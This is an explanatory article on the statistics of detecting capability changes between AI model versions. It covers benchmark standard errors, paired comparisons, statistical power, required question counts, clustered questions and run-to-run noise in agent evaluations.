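# Statistical detectability of capability changes between successive AI model versions

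## What it takes to tell two model versions apart

The statistical detectability of a capability change is the chance that testing will reveal a real difference in ability between two versions of an AI model. Developers release new versions often and usually publish test scores with them. A higher score can come from a better model or from luck, because a test includes only some of the questions it could have, and a model may answer the same question differently each time. If the gain from one version to the next is small compared with the variation due to luck, a test of those two versions will usually miss it, even if such gains add up to an obvious improvement over many versions.

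The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is most often the percentage it gets right. Papers often report these percentages on their own. The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites a count of 445 benchmark papers, of which only 16% included any statistical test.

### The uncertainty in a score

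A model that answers half the questions on a 500-question benchmark correctly would have scored slightly differently on another 500 questions of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an unlimited pool of possible ones. The standard error is then the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on the whole pool. For answers marked right or wrong, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions. Here that is √(0.5 × 0.5/500) = 0.0224, or about 2.2 percentage points.

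A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, in this case from 45.6% to 54.4%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that intervals computed this way would contain the true value 95% of the time over many valid uses, but that the 95% doesn't apply to any single interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, so 500 is not far above the limit. The error bars on developers' charts mostly show one standard error each way, about half the width of a 95% interval, which makes the scores look more precise than they are.

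Two model versions normally answer the same questions, which allows a paired comparison. The difference on each question is +1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. Questions that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other, and subtracting removes much of that shared difficulty. If these differences have a standard deviation (their typical spread around the average) of 0.5, the standard error of the average difference over 500 questions is 0.5/√500 = 0.0224, or 2.2 points. If the versions had answered separate sets of questions, their standard errors of 2.24 points each would have combined to √(2.24² + 2.24²) = 3.2 points.

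A spread of 0.5 means that the two versions get different results on about a quarter of the questions, or 125 out of 500. If the new version is truly 1.5 points better, it will on average correctly answer about 66 questions that the old one missed and miss about 59 that the old one got right, for a net gain of 7.5 questions.

To judge whether a measured difference could be luck, an analyst divides it by its standard error to get z. If the two versions were equal, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 5% of the time, and by convention a result outside that range counts as statistically significant. With a standard error of 2.24 points, the measured difference has to reach 1.96 × 2.24 = 4.4 points. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if there were no real difference and every other assumption of the analysis held.

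Whether a gap between two models is statistically significant depends on the standard errors as well as the gap's size. In a hypothetical example from Miller, one model leads another by 2.5 points on a mathematics benchmark of 5,000 questions and trails by 3.1 points on a coding benchmark of 164. The standard errors are 0.7 points in mathematics and 2.1 in coding, so only the smaller gap is significant.

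### Ten gains of 1.5 points

In a hypothetical series of eleven model versions, the first has a true score of 50% and each later version's true score is 1.5 points higher than the last, so the eleventh's is 65%. All eleven answer the same 500 questions, and the differences between any two have the spread of 0.5 used above.

For a single step, the expected z is 1.5/2.24 = 0.67. The measured z will scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 1, so it passes 1.96 only if chance adds more than 1.96 − 0.67 = 1.29, which happens 9.9% of the time. In another 0.4% of cases, z falls below −1.96 and the analyst reports a significant decline in a model that has improved. Adding the two gives a statistical power (the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size) of about 10%. Over ten steps, an analyst should expect to flag about one. A step has to measure at least 4.4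 points to be flagged as an improvement, almost three times its true size, so any improvement that is flagged will be overestimated.

Versions further apart are easier to separate:

| Steps between the two versions | True gain (points) | Expected z | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 10% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.34 | 27% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.01 | 52% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 2.68 | 77% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 3.35 | 92% |
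| 10 | 15.0 | 6.71 | almost 100% |

The smallest true gain that the test can detect with 80% power, called the minimum detectable difference, is about 6.3 points, or a little over four steps. The first and last versions differ by 15 points, which gives z = 15/2.24 = 6.7. If the two versions were equal, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance in about one of every 50 billion tests.

Ten successive improvements that are each too small to detect can add up to one that is easy to detect. Summing the ten measured differences between neighbouring versions cancels the score of every middle version, which is added once and subtracted once, and leaves the last score minus the first. The true gain is ten times the average gain per step, but the error is still that of a single comparison between two models.

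An analyst can do better still by fitting a straight line through all eleven scores. If each score has an independent error of 1.6 points, the error in the difference between two scores is √(1.6² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.3 points, in line with the paired standard error. Any error the versions share because they face the same questions moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. With the versions numbered from 0 to 10, their average is 5, and the squared distances from it add up to 2 × (25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1) = 110. The standard error of the slope is therefore 1.6/√110 ≈ 0.15 points per version. The slope is 1.5, so z is about 9.8.

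Both of the large z values depend on assumptions. The first and last versions might disagree on many more questions than neighbouring versions do, but even if their correct answers were independent, the standard error would rise only to 3.1 points and z would still be 4.9. The z of 9.8 for the fitted line is less secure. It is too high if versions close in the series tend to miss the same questions, because their errors are then not independent.

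Checking ten steps one at a time also increases the chance of a false alarm. At the 5% level, ten comparisons of identical models would produce an average of 0.5 false alarms. The simplest correction divides the 5% by ten, which raises the threshold for z to 2.81 and cuts the power for each 1.5-point step to under 2%. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's paired method to any number of models. From a comparison of six openly available models on 1,497 shared questions, the paper concludes that claims about which model beats which hold up only when the analysis accounts for both the pairing and the number of comparisons.

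### "Not significantly different" and "the same"

If the measured gain for one of the ten steps is exactly the true 1.5 points, the P value is 0.50, which is far from significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.9 to +5.9 points, so it includes zero but also a gain almost four times the real one. This result doesn't show that the update changed nothing. Greenland and colleagues list that inference among 25 common mistakes, because a P value above 0.05 leaves "no difference" as only one of many possibilities, and never the one that fits the data best unless the measured difference is exactly zero. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that an ordinary significance test can only provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, so showing that a difference is negligible requires another tool, such as an equivalence test.

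In medicine, many inconclusive trials delayed recognition of an effective treatment. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks. Only five found a significant effect, but together the trials showed a highly significant 22% reduction in deaths.

Mirzadeh and colleagues made the GSM-Symbolic benchmark by swapping new names and numbers into 100 grade-school mathematics problems from an older benchmark, GSM8K. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a tutorial from the machine-learning conference ICLR, reanalysed the published scores of 25 language models on both sets. Tested individually, 21 models showed no significant difference, three did worse on the new questions and one did better. The tutorial then tested the largest model from each of seven families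 together and found a decline that was just significant, with a P value of 0.047. For the smallest models, the P value was 0.078. Pooling the models strengthened the evidence only slightly, and it remained weak.

Unlike equality, statistical indistinguishability is not transitive. Version A can be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A and C differ significantly. Suppose the first, third and fifth versions in the example score exactly their true 50%, 53% and 56%. The first and third are 3 points apart, as are the third and fifth, and neither difference is significant (z = 1.34). The first and fifth are 6 points apart, which is a significant difference (z = 2.68).

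Real comparisons can show the same pattern. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) tested 18 models on marking programming assignments and found significant differences in about 95% of pairs. The exceptions included GPT-4.1, which was indistinguishable from both Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. This doesn't imply that Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were indistinguishable from each other.

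Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, built a theory of preference on this pattern. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, reproduces his example of someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. If 401 cups range from one cube to five, each a hundredth of a cube sweeter than the cup before, the drinker will be indifferent between any cup and its neighbour, but not between the first and the last. Luce called such an ordering a semiorder. In its simplest form, one item ranks above another only if it leads by more than a fixed threshold. On the 500-question benchmark, the threshold is the 4.4 points a measured difference must reach. Unlike Luce's example, the benchmark involves chance, so a repeat with fresh questions might well detect a step that the first attempt missed.

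### Adjacent, fixed-baseline and trend comparisons

The example has used three different comparisons, and statisticians had names for all of them long before language models. *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models* (Schad, Vasishth and colleagues, 2018) describes them for psychology experiments, where they are called contrasts.

| Comparison | What it sets side by side | Statisticians' name | Expected z in the example |
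|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | Each version and the one just before it | Repeated contrast | 0.67 at every step |
| Fixed-baseline | Each version and the same earlier model | Treatment contrast | 0.67 at the first step, 6.7 at the tenth |
| Trend | All versions, through a fitted rate of change | Polynomial contrast | 9.8 over the whole series |

Comparing adjacent versions is the natural choice for a developer who wants to know whether the latest update helped or broke something. Its weakness is that the gain to be detected doesn't grow as the series gets longer.

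A fixed-baseline comparison measures each new model against the same earlier one, the reference model, so gains accumulate across versions. The reference model must still be available to test, or at least have a score from the same questions under the same conditions. Any error in its score affects every comparison. If the reference model scored 2 points too low by chance, all ten later comparisons overstate the gain by 2 points.

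A trend estimate uses every model, so it depends less on any one of them. But it assumes a shape, usually a straight line, and gives only an average rate. A fitted slope of 1.5 points per version could come from ten equal steps or from nine flat ones and a single jump. Schad and colleagues advise choosing the comparison before seeing the results. Eleven versions give 55 possible pairs, and someone who has seen the results can find a pair to support most conclusions.

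### Scores and capabilities

The arithmetic so far concerns scores, which can change separately from the capabilities they are supposed to indicate. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US government's standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in the first but not the second, because only the second carries question-sampling noise, the uncertainty from having only some of the possible questions. The standard errors in the ten-step example include this noise. Someone interested only in those 500 questions would face just run-to-run noise, the variation when the same model repeats the same test, and could reduce it by running the test many times.

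Even a model's accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions can change while the model stays the same. Microsoft's small model Phi-3.5-mini scored 88.0% on the 100 original GSM8K problems and 82.1% on GSM-Symbolic. In one of the problem templates, the new version used larger numbers than the original. For that template, the ICLR tutorial estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums right 82.1% of the time with the larger numbers and 86.6% with a range closer to the original, a gap of 4.5 points from arithmetic alone. A change of that size between two versions of a model, three times the steps in the example, could easily be mistaken for a change in reasoning ability. Adding more questions of the same kind would reduce the standard error but would not remove the misleading gap.

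The example's numbers were chosen to make the effect visible, so we don't yet know whether real releases resemble its ten steps. With 10,000 questions instead of 500, the standard error would fall to 0.5 points and a single 1.5-point step would show up 85% of the time. If each step were 8 points, the 500-question test would be enough. Whether a change between real versions is detectable depends on how much they gain, how many questions they disagree on, how noisy the tests are, and whether the gains arrive evenly or in jumps.

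## How many questions a benchmark needs to show a small gain

In the ten-step example, the benchmark had 500 questions, which determined its power. An analyst planning a test can instead choose the smallest gain worth detecting, then calculate how many questions are needed to detect it. Miller, in a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, gives a formula for this.

### Miller's formula

Miller separates question-sampling noise from run-to-run noise by splitting a model's score on each question into its average over many attempts and a single attempt's deviation from that average. The variances (squared standard deviations) of the two parts add up to the variance of the scores.

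An analyst who doesn't have the question-by-question differences can calculate the standard error of a paired comparison as √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores and r is the correlation between the models' scores across questions. In Miller's hypothetical mathematics benchmark, each model's standard error is 0.7 points and r is 0.5, so the difference between their scores also has a standard error of 0.7 points. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference would be 1.0 points.

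For 80% power, the true gain has to be 2.80 standard errors. The first 1.96 take it to the significance threshold, and another 0.84 ensure that bad luck pulls the measured difference below the threshold only 20% of the time. Solving for the number of questions gives

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) / δ²

- n is the number of independent questions.
- δ is the true gain to detect, as a fraction (0.03 for 3 points).
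- z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power.
- ω² is the variance, from question to question, of the gap between the two models' long-run average scores.
- σ₁² and σ₂² are the models' run-to-run variances on a single question, averaged over all questions.
- K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of times the two models answer each question.

In the paper's worked example, the gain to detect is 3 points. Miller sets the run-to-run terms to zero and ω² to 1/9, so n = 7.85 × (1/9)/0.03² ≈ 969, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. But ω² should be 1/12 under Miller's assumptions, which are that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the correlation between the models is 0.5. Each model's scores then have a variance of 1/12, and the differences between them have a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12, which gives 727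 questions. A variance of 1/9 would require a correlation of 1/3.

Leaving out run-to-run noise makes a much bigger difference. Miller can leave it out because the example scores a model by the probability it assigns to the correct answer, which doesn't work for models that reason before they answer. Elsewhere, Miller uses 1/6 for each model's run-to-run variance. With one answer per question, adding those variances raises the requirement from 969 questions to about 3,900. On a benchmark of 198 questions, Miller finds that the minimum detectable difference falls from 13.2 points to 7.5 when both models answer each question ten times instead of once.

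### Questions needed for gains of 3 points or less

If answers are simply right or wrong and each version answers once, the sum of the three variance terms is almost exactly the share of questions on which the two versions get different results. This gives the number of questions needed at 5% significance and 80% power:

| True gain (points) | Versions differ on 25% of questions | Differ on 10% | Differ on 5% |
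|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,200 | 870 | 440 |
| 2 | 4,900 | 2,000 | 980 |
| 1.5 | 8,700 | 3,500 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 19,600 | 7,800 | 3,900 |
| 0.5 | 78,500 | 31,400 | 15,700 |

The 25% column corresponds to the standard deviation of 0.5 in the ten-step example. Halving the gain quadruples the number of questions needed. A music-perception benchmark in *Music I Care About* (2026) roughly followed this rule. Going from 75 questions to 300 halved the smallest gap that reached significance, from 12 points to 6. Those gaps aren't directly comparable with the table because each test pooled ten random subsets of questions per model.

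Many well-known benchmarks are far smaller than the table requires. The same calculation gives their minimum detectable differences, in points:

| Benchmark | Questions or tasks | Versions differ on 25% | Differ on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 75 | 16.2 | 10.2 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 164 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
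| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | about 300 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 500 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5,000 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

On GPQA Diamond, a 10-point gain means about 20 more correct answers. Such tests stay small partly because they are expensive to make. Bowyer and colleagues cite a benchmark of 510 legal contracts, which law students labelled and attorneys checked at an estimated cost of $2 million. At the same price per contract, the 2,200 contracts needed to detect a 3-point gain would cost more than $8 million.

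Two versions that agree on most questions are easier to compare, because fewer answers change by luck. This benefit is limited on small tests. If two versions differ on 5% of GPQA Diamond, only about ten questions distinguish them, and the new version would have to answer at least nine of those correctly for a significant result. With counts that low, the formula is only a rough guide.

### Underpowered comparisons in language processing

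In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues used simulations to estimate the statistical power of typical language-processing experiments. They assumed a true gain and a rate of agreement between two models, generated many sets of answers from those assumptions, and counted how often a paired test found a significant difference. They based the assumed values on published improvements and on the answers of ten high-performing models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

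Three of the GLUE test sets were too small to reliably detect improvements of the average size researchers reported. On the smallest, with 147 questions, the minimum detectable difference was 5.3 points and the average claimed improvement was 1.7. On two others, with about 1,800 questions each, the minimums were 1.6 and 1.0 points, and the average claimed improvement was about 0.6 on both. On the five larger GLUE test sets and on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the average claimed improvement was above the minimum. The team estimated that only 46% of the individual comparisons it collected had adequate power.

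Solving Miller's formula for the disagreement rate gives roughly 2% to 6% for these minimum detectable differences. The leading models were already scoring above 90% on all of these test sets, which limits how often they could disagree. Two models that both score 95%, for example, can differ on at most 10% of the questions. Detecting a gain of a given size therefore takes fewer questions near the top of a benchmark, but the gains still available there are also smaller.

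Machine translation tests were slightly better at detecting small gains. Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely they match human reference translations. Card and colleagues estimated that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences has about 75% power to detect a difference of 1 BLEU point, just short of the usual 80%. They based this on four pairs of English–German systems, so it may not apply to other languages. Studies using human ratings were worse at detecting differences. The most common design had three people rate each of 100 items, and with typical variation it lacked adequate power unless the systems differed by at least a fifth of the rating scale.

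Safety tests often have to detect a change in something rare. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and an update halves that rate, the improvement is half a percentage point. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that eight widely used test suites would have between 15% and 59% power to detect it. Reaching 80% power takes about 4,670 prompts per model in an unpaired two-sided test. That is far fewer than the 78,500 in the table for a half-point gain, because scores vary little when nearly every answer is safe. A suite too small for this comparison may still be large enough to put a useful upper limit on one model's rate of harmful answers.

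### Questions that come in groups

Miller's n is the number of independent questions, but many benchmarks contain groups of related ones. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong, so each extra question on the same passage adds less information than a question on a new one.

Miller's correction, the clustered standard error, adds a term to the square of the ordinary standard error. To compute this term, the analyst multiplies the deviations from the average score for every pair of questions in the same group, sums the products, counting each pair twice, and divides by n², where n is the number of questions. The square root of the total is the clustered standard error. If a model tends to get questions in a group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the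 standard error grows. To compare two versions, the analyst does the same calculation with the differences between their scores on each question.

For Anthropic models on DROP, the correction roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. Since the number of questions needed depends on the square of the standard error, DROP's 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by about 10%.

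Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how using fewer problem templates affects the variation in scores on GSM-Symbolic, which has many variants of each template. A small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws of 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when each draw had ten variants from each of ten templates.

A standard rule from survey research explains most of the increase. Grouping questions multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between questions in the same group. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which gives a factor of 7.7 for ten variants per template. The 100 problems are therefore worth about 13 independent ones, and adding more variants of the same ten templates could not raise that above 13.5. The measured increase was larger than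 the rule predicts, mainly because the 100-template draws used up much of the available pool, which made their scores unusually stable.

Software tasks from the same project were much less alike. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 code repositories, and differences between repositories accounted for only about 3% of the variation in a typical system's results. Choosing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 points to 9.0. Both of Qiu's experiments concern one model's score at a time. A paired comparison could remove part of the added variation, because subtracting one version's score from the other's cancels any difficulty that a template or repository poses equally to both.

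### Intervals for small benchmarks

All these calculations use the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer and colleagues tested how well this approximation works with few questions. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 tests with 3 questions, 200 with 10, 200 with 30 and 200 with 100. Because they knew the true accuracy, they could count how often an interval contained it.

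At 100 questions, the normal method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and the rate was lower on shorter tests. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers many times, also contained the true value less than 95% of the time. When the questions came in groups, even the clustered standard error gave intervals that were too narrow. Intervals for paired comparisons with few questions were also too narrow.

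The normal method can also give impossible intervals. If a model answers 19 of 20 questions correctly, its 95% interval runs from 85% to 105%. If the model gets all 20 right, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, even though 20 correct answers don't prove that the model is perfect.

For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a simple Bayesian interval. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely and updates on the number of right and wrong answers. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both give a lower limit of 84%. To compare two models on the same questions, they recommend a Bayesian method that also estimates the correlation between the models' answers.

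Later simulations support the Wilson interval but not the paired method. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested methods for benchmarks with fewer than 100 questions. For paired right-or-wrong answers, the Bonett–Price interval performed best. It adds one to the number of questions that only the new version got right and one to the number that only the old version got right, then applies a formula based on the normal distribution. In the worst cases, it contained the true difference more often than the Bayesian intervals did, and it produced fewer false alarms. No bootstrap method reached 95% coverage on such data, even at 100 questions.

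Better confidence intervals mostly correct the normal method's tendency to understate uncertainty. A benchmark of 75 tasks is still too small to detect a gain of a few points. On a benchmark the size of GPQA Diamond, the choice of interval matters much less than the 10-point minimum detectable difference.

### Accuracy on this benchmark and on questions like these

An analyst could avoid most of these requirements by claiming a gain only on the benchmark's exact questions. NIST calls accuracy on those questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". Only estimates of generalized accuracy include question-sampling noise, which makes their intervals wider. For benchmark accuracy, ω² drops out of Miller's formula.

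If both versions answer each of 198 questions 100 times, the minimum detectable difference is 1.1 points for benchmark accuracy and 6.7 points for generalized accuracy, according to Miller's figures. Unlimited repetition would reduce the minimum to zero for benchmark accuracy, but only to 6.6 points for generalized accuracy.

Benchmark accuracy is enough to support a claim that an update raised the score on GPQA Diamond. It is also enough for a company whose fixed list of test tasks covers the whole job it wants done. A claim that the new version is better at graduate-level science needs generalized accuracy, because it extends to questions outside the test. Release announcements usually suggest this broader kind of claim, which a gain in benchmark accuracy alone does not support.

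According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the usual calculation (the standard deviation of the results divided by √n) gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. NIST also tried a statistical model that jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. It produced narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did on results from 22 AI models and three benchmarks. The added precision depends on extra assumptions, such as how difficulty varies across questions, which analysts can partly check against the data.

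Generalized accuracy also assumes that the questions are a random sample of some wider set, and few benchmarks select them that way. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 17% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their questions, and 12% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to obtain. A standard error measures chance variation from random sampling, so it doesn't include the error from choosing questions that are easier, or more familiar to models, than the ones people care about.

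### What papers and developers report

The 16% figure for statistical testing also comes from the review by Bean and colleagues. It is the share of papers that used either uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so the share that used tests may be lower. The figure covers papers that introduce benchmarks, so it isn't direct evidence about the charts that developers publish with new models.

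On those charts, error bars are often missing or hard to interpret. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites a Scale AI leaderboard that labels its error bars only as a "range". Anthropic said the bars on some recent results came from bootstrap sampling within problems, but did not specify whether they showed standard errors or confidence intervals. The only clearly labelled 95% intervals the post's author had found were from METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

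Miller recommends that developers publish the difference between each pair of models, its standard error and the correlation between their scores. A reader who has only the two percentage scores cannot work out how many questions the versions disagreed on, and has to use the less precise unpaired formula. For two versions scoring near 50% on GPQA Diamond, using that formula raises the minimum detectable difference from 10 points to 14.

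## How much scores change when the same model is run again

Miller's formula includes a term for run-to-run noise, which an analyst can estimate only by running the same model on the same test several times. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus observe in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) that most papers on AI agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) report a single attempt at each task. When researchers repeat the runs, an unchanged model's score often moves by more than the 1.5-point steps in the ten-step example.

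### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens. At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable one, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same answer.

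Answers vary between runs even at temperature 0. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding errors depend on the order of the operations, which can change with the hardware and with the other requests a server is handling. If two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from different text.

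Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such case, in which Qwen3-32B was run twice at temperature 0 on the same task in the code of the web framework Django. The two outputs were identical for the first 93 tokens. The model then wrote in the first run that it would search for a particular piece of code, and in the second that it would check the Django source code. In the first run, it searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

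Scores can also vary because of an agent's tools, for example if a command takes longer on one run than on another, or because of the grader, if another model marks the answers. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested ten reasoning strategies and twelve models on six tasks, repeating each combination 30 times. They used o3-mini to mark the answers on one task, Humanity's Last Exam, and warn that some of the variation in those scores may come from the marking.

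In the same study, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 did not narrow the spread of scores. Some of the strategies rate partial solutions as they search. On the number puzzle Game of 24, replacing those ratings with exact ones raised the average score and made it more stable.

Run-to-run noise can also be small. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports three runs of Qwen3-VL-8B at temperature 0. The standard deviation between runs was below 0.5 points on all five tasks it measured.

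### Total noise and its two parts

The law of total variance says that the variance of a score is the sum of two parts: the variance between questions and the average variance within a question. Suppose a model has a chance pᵢ of answering question i correctly, and the average of these chances is p. A single answer to question i has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The parts are then:

- Run-to-run variance: the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which equals p minus the average of pᵢ².
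- Question-sampling variance: the variance of pᵢ, which equals the average of pᵢ² minus p².

When the run-to-run variance and the question-sampling variance are added, the average of pᵢ² cancels, leaving p − p², or p(1 − p). The basic standard error formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), uses this variance, so it already includes both kinds of noise when the model answers each question once. If a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 10% chance on the rest, the total variance of 0.25 consists of 0.09 from run-to-run noise and 0.16 from question sampling.

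Averaging K answers per question divides the run-to-run variance by K, as in Miller's formula. The question-sampling variance stays the same, because more attempts at the same questions give no information about other questions.

Pairing two versions' scores by question removes much of the question-sampling noise but none of the run-to-run noise. The two run-to-run variances add because, on any given question, random variation in one version's score is independent of the other's.

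### Wang's measurements

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) applied this split to millions of graded answers from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. Wang calculated the paired standard error for every pair of models on each benchmark and focused on pairs with similar scores. Some leaderboards instead calculate error bars by comparing every model with one fixed baseline, which can mislead because two models may resemble each other much more than either resembles the baseline.

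With one answer per question, the total paired standard error of the difference between two models' scores was close to √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error of a single model's score p on n questions. On 500 questions, that is 2.2 points for models scoring about 50%, 1.8 points at 80% and 1.3 points at 90%. Readers can therefore estimate the paired standard error from the published percentages, without knowing how many questions the models disagreed on.

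Wang explains the pattern by assuming that two similar AI models have the same chance of answering any given question correctly, and that these chances follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which puts most questions near 0% or 100%. Run-to-run noise then makes up exactly half of the variance of a single model's score. Pairing removes the other half, leaving the run-to-run variances of the two models, which add up to p(1 − p). Two such models that both score 50% would get different results on a quarter of the questions, the same rate of disagreement as in the ten-step example.

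The rule does not hold for multiple-choice tests where models score little better than guessing. The noise on those tests is closer to the level for an unpaired comparison. All of Wang's data come from tests with answers marked right or wrong, and the analysis does not correct for related questions.

Wang also found that run-to-run noise is usually larger than question-sampling noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, each model answered every problem about 1,000 times. The run-to-run standard error was about twice the question-sampling one, which means that run-to-run noise accounted for about four-fifths of the variance. If the variance of 0.25 in the ten-step example splits in the same proportion, into 0.20 and 0.05, repeating the questions has this effect:

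| Answers per question from each version | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable difference (points) | Power for a 1.5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 6.3 | 10% |
| 5 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 20% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 28% |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 2.8 | 32% |

Most of the benefit of rerunning a model comes from the first few repeats. Even with unlimited repeats, a 500-question test would miss a single 1.5-point change between versions about two-thirds of the time, because it has too few questions.

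Repeated runs help more when the models being compared are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, using the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The standard error from sampling questions was only about a sixth of the standard error from rerunning the same model. Averaging the results of five consecutive checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) raised the z-score for the difference between the training runs from 1.7 to 3.5.

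Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for asking each question several times. On the coding benchmark CRUXEval, total noise was about the same at temperatures 0.8 and 0.2, but most of it came from run-to-run variation at 0.8 and from the sampling of questions at 0.2. A model answers more consistently at the lower temperature, but its score doesn't predict its performance on other questions any better. For this reason, *VANTAGE-Bench* advises against using its own small run-to-run deviations to judge whether two models differ.

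An average over many attempts can also hide what a model could achieve with retries. In a hypothetical example from Wang, one model has a 10% chance of solving each question, while another always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, 50% against 10%. But if a computer can check the answers, as with formal proofs, the first model will eventually solve every question through retries, while the second will still solve only half.

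### How many runs a coding agent needs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between runs. They tested three openly available models, each with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model run commands and edit files) and at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

The standard deviation across runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the standard deviation, and with one scaffold it cut the average score of the model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% to 20.4%. Wang's statistical model implies standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.5 points at the scores these agents achieved. This fits the measurements well, given that ten runs provide only a rough estimate of each standard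 deviation.

These figures determine how many runs a comparison needs. If runs have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n runs has a standard error of σ/√n, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For 80% power, the true gain Δ has to be 2.80 times that standard error, as in Miller's formula. Solving for n gives

n = 2 × (2.80 × σ/Δ)²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 1-point gain takes 2 × 4.2² = 35.3 runs per agent, which rounds up to 36. Detecting a 2-point gain takes 8.8, or 9 runs. The number of runs needed to detect a 1-point gain falls to 8 at the lowest standard deviation the team measured and rises to 51 at the highest. Running two agents 36 times each on SWE-bench Verified would take 36,000 attempts.

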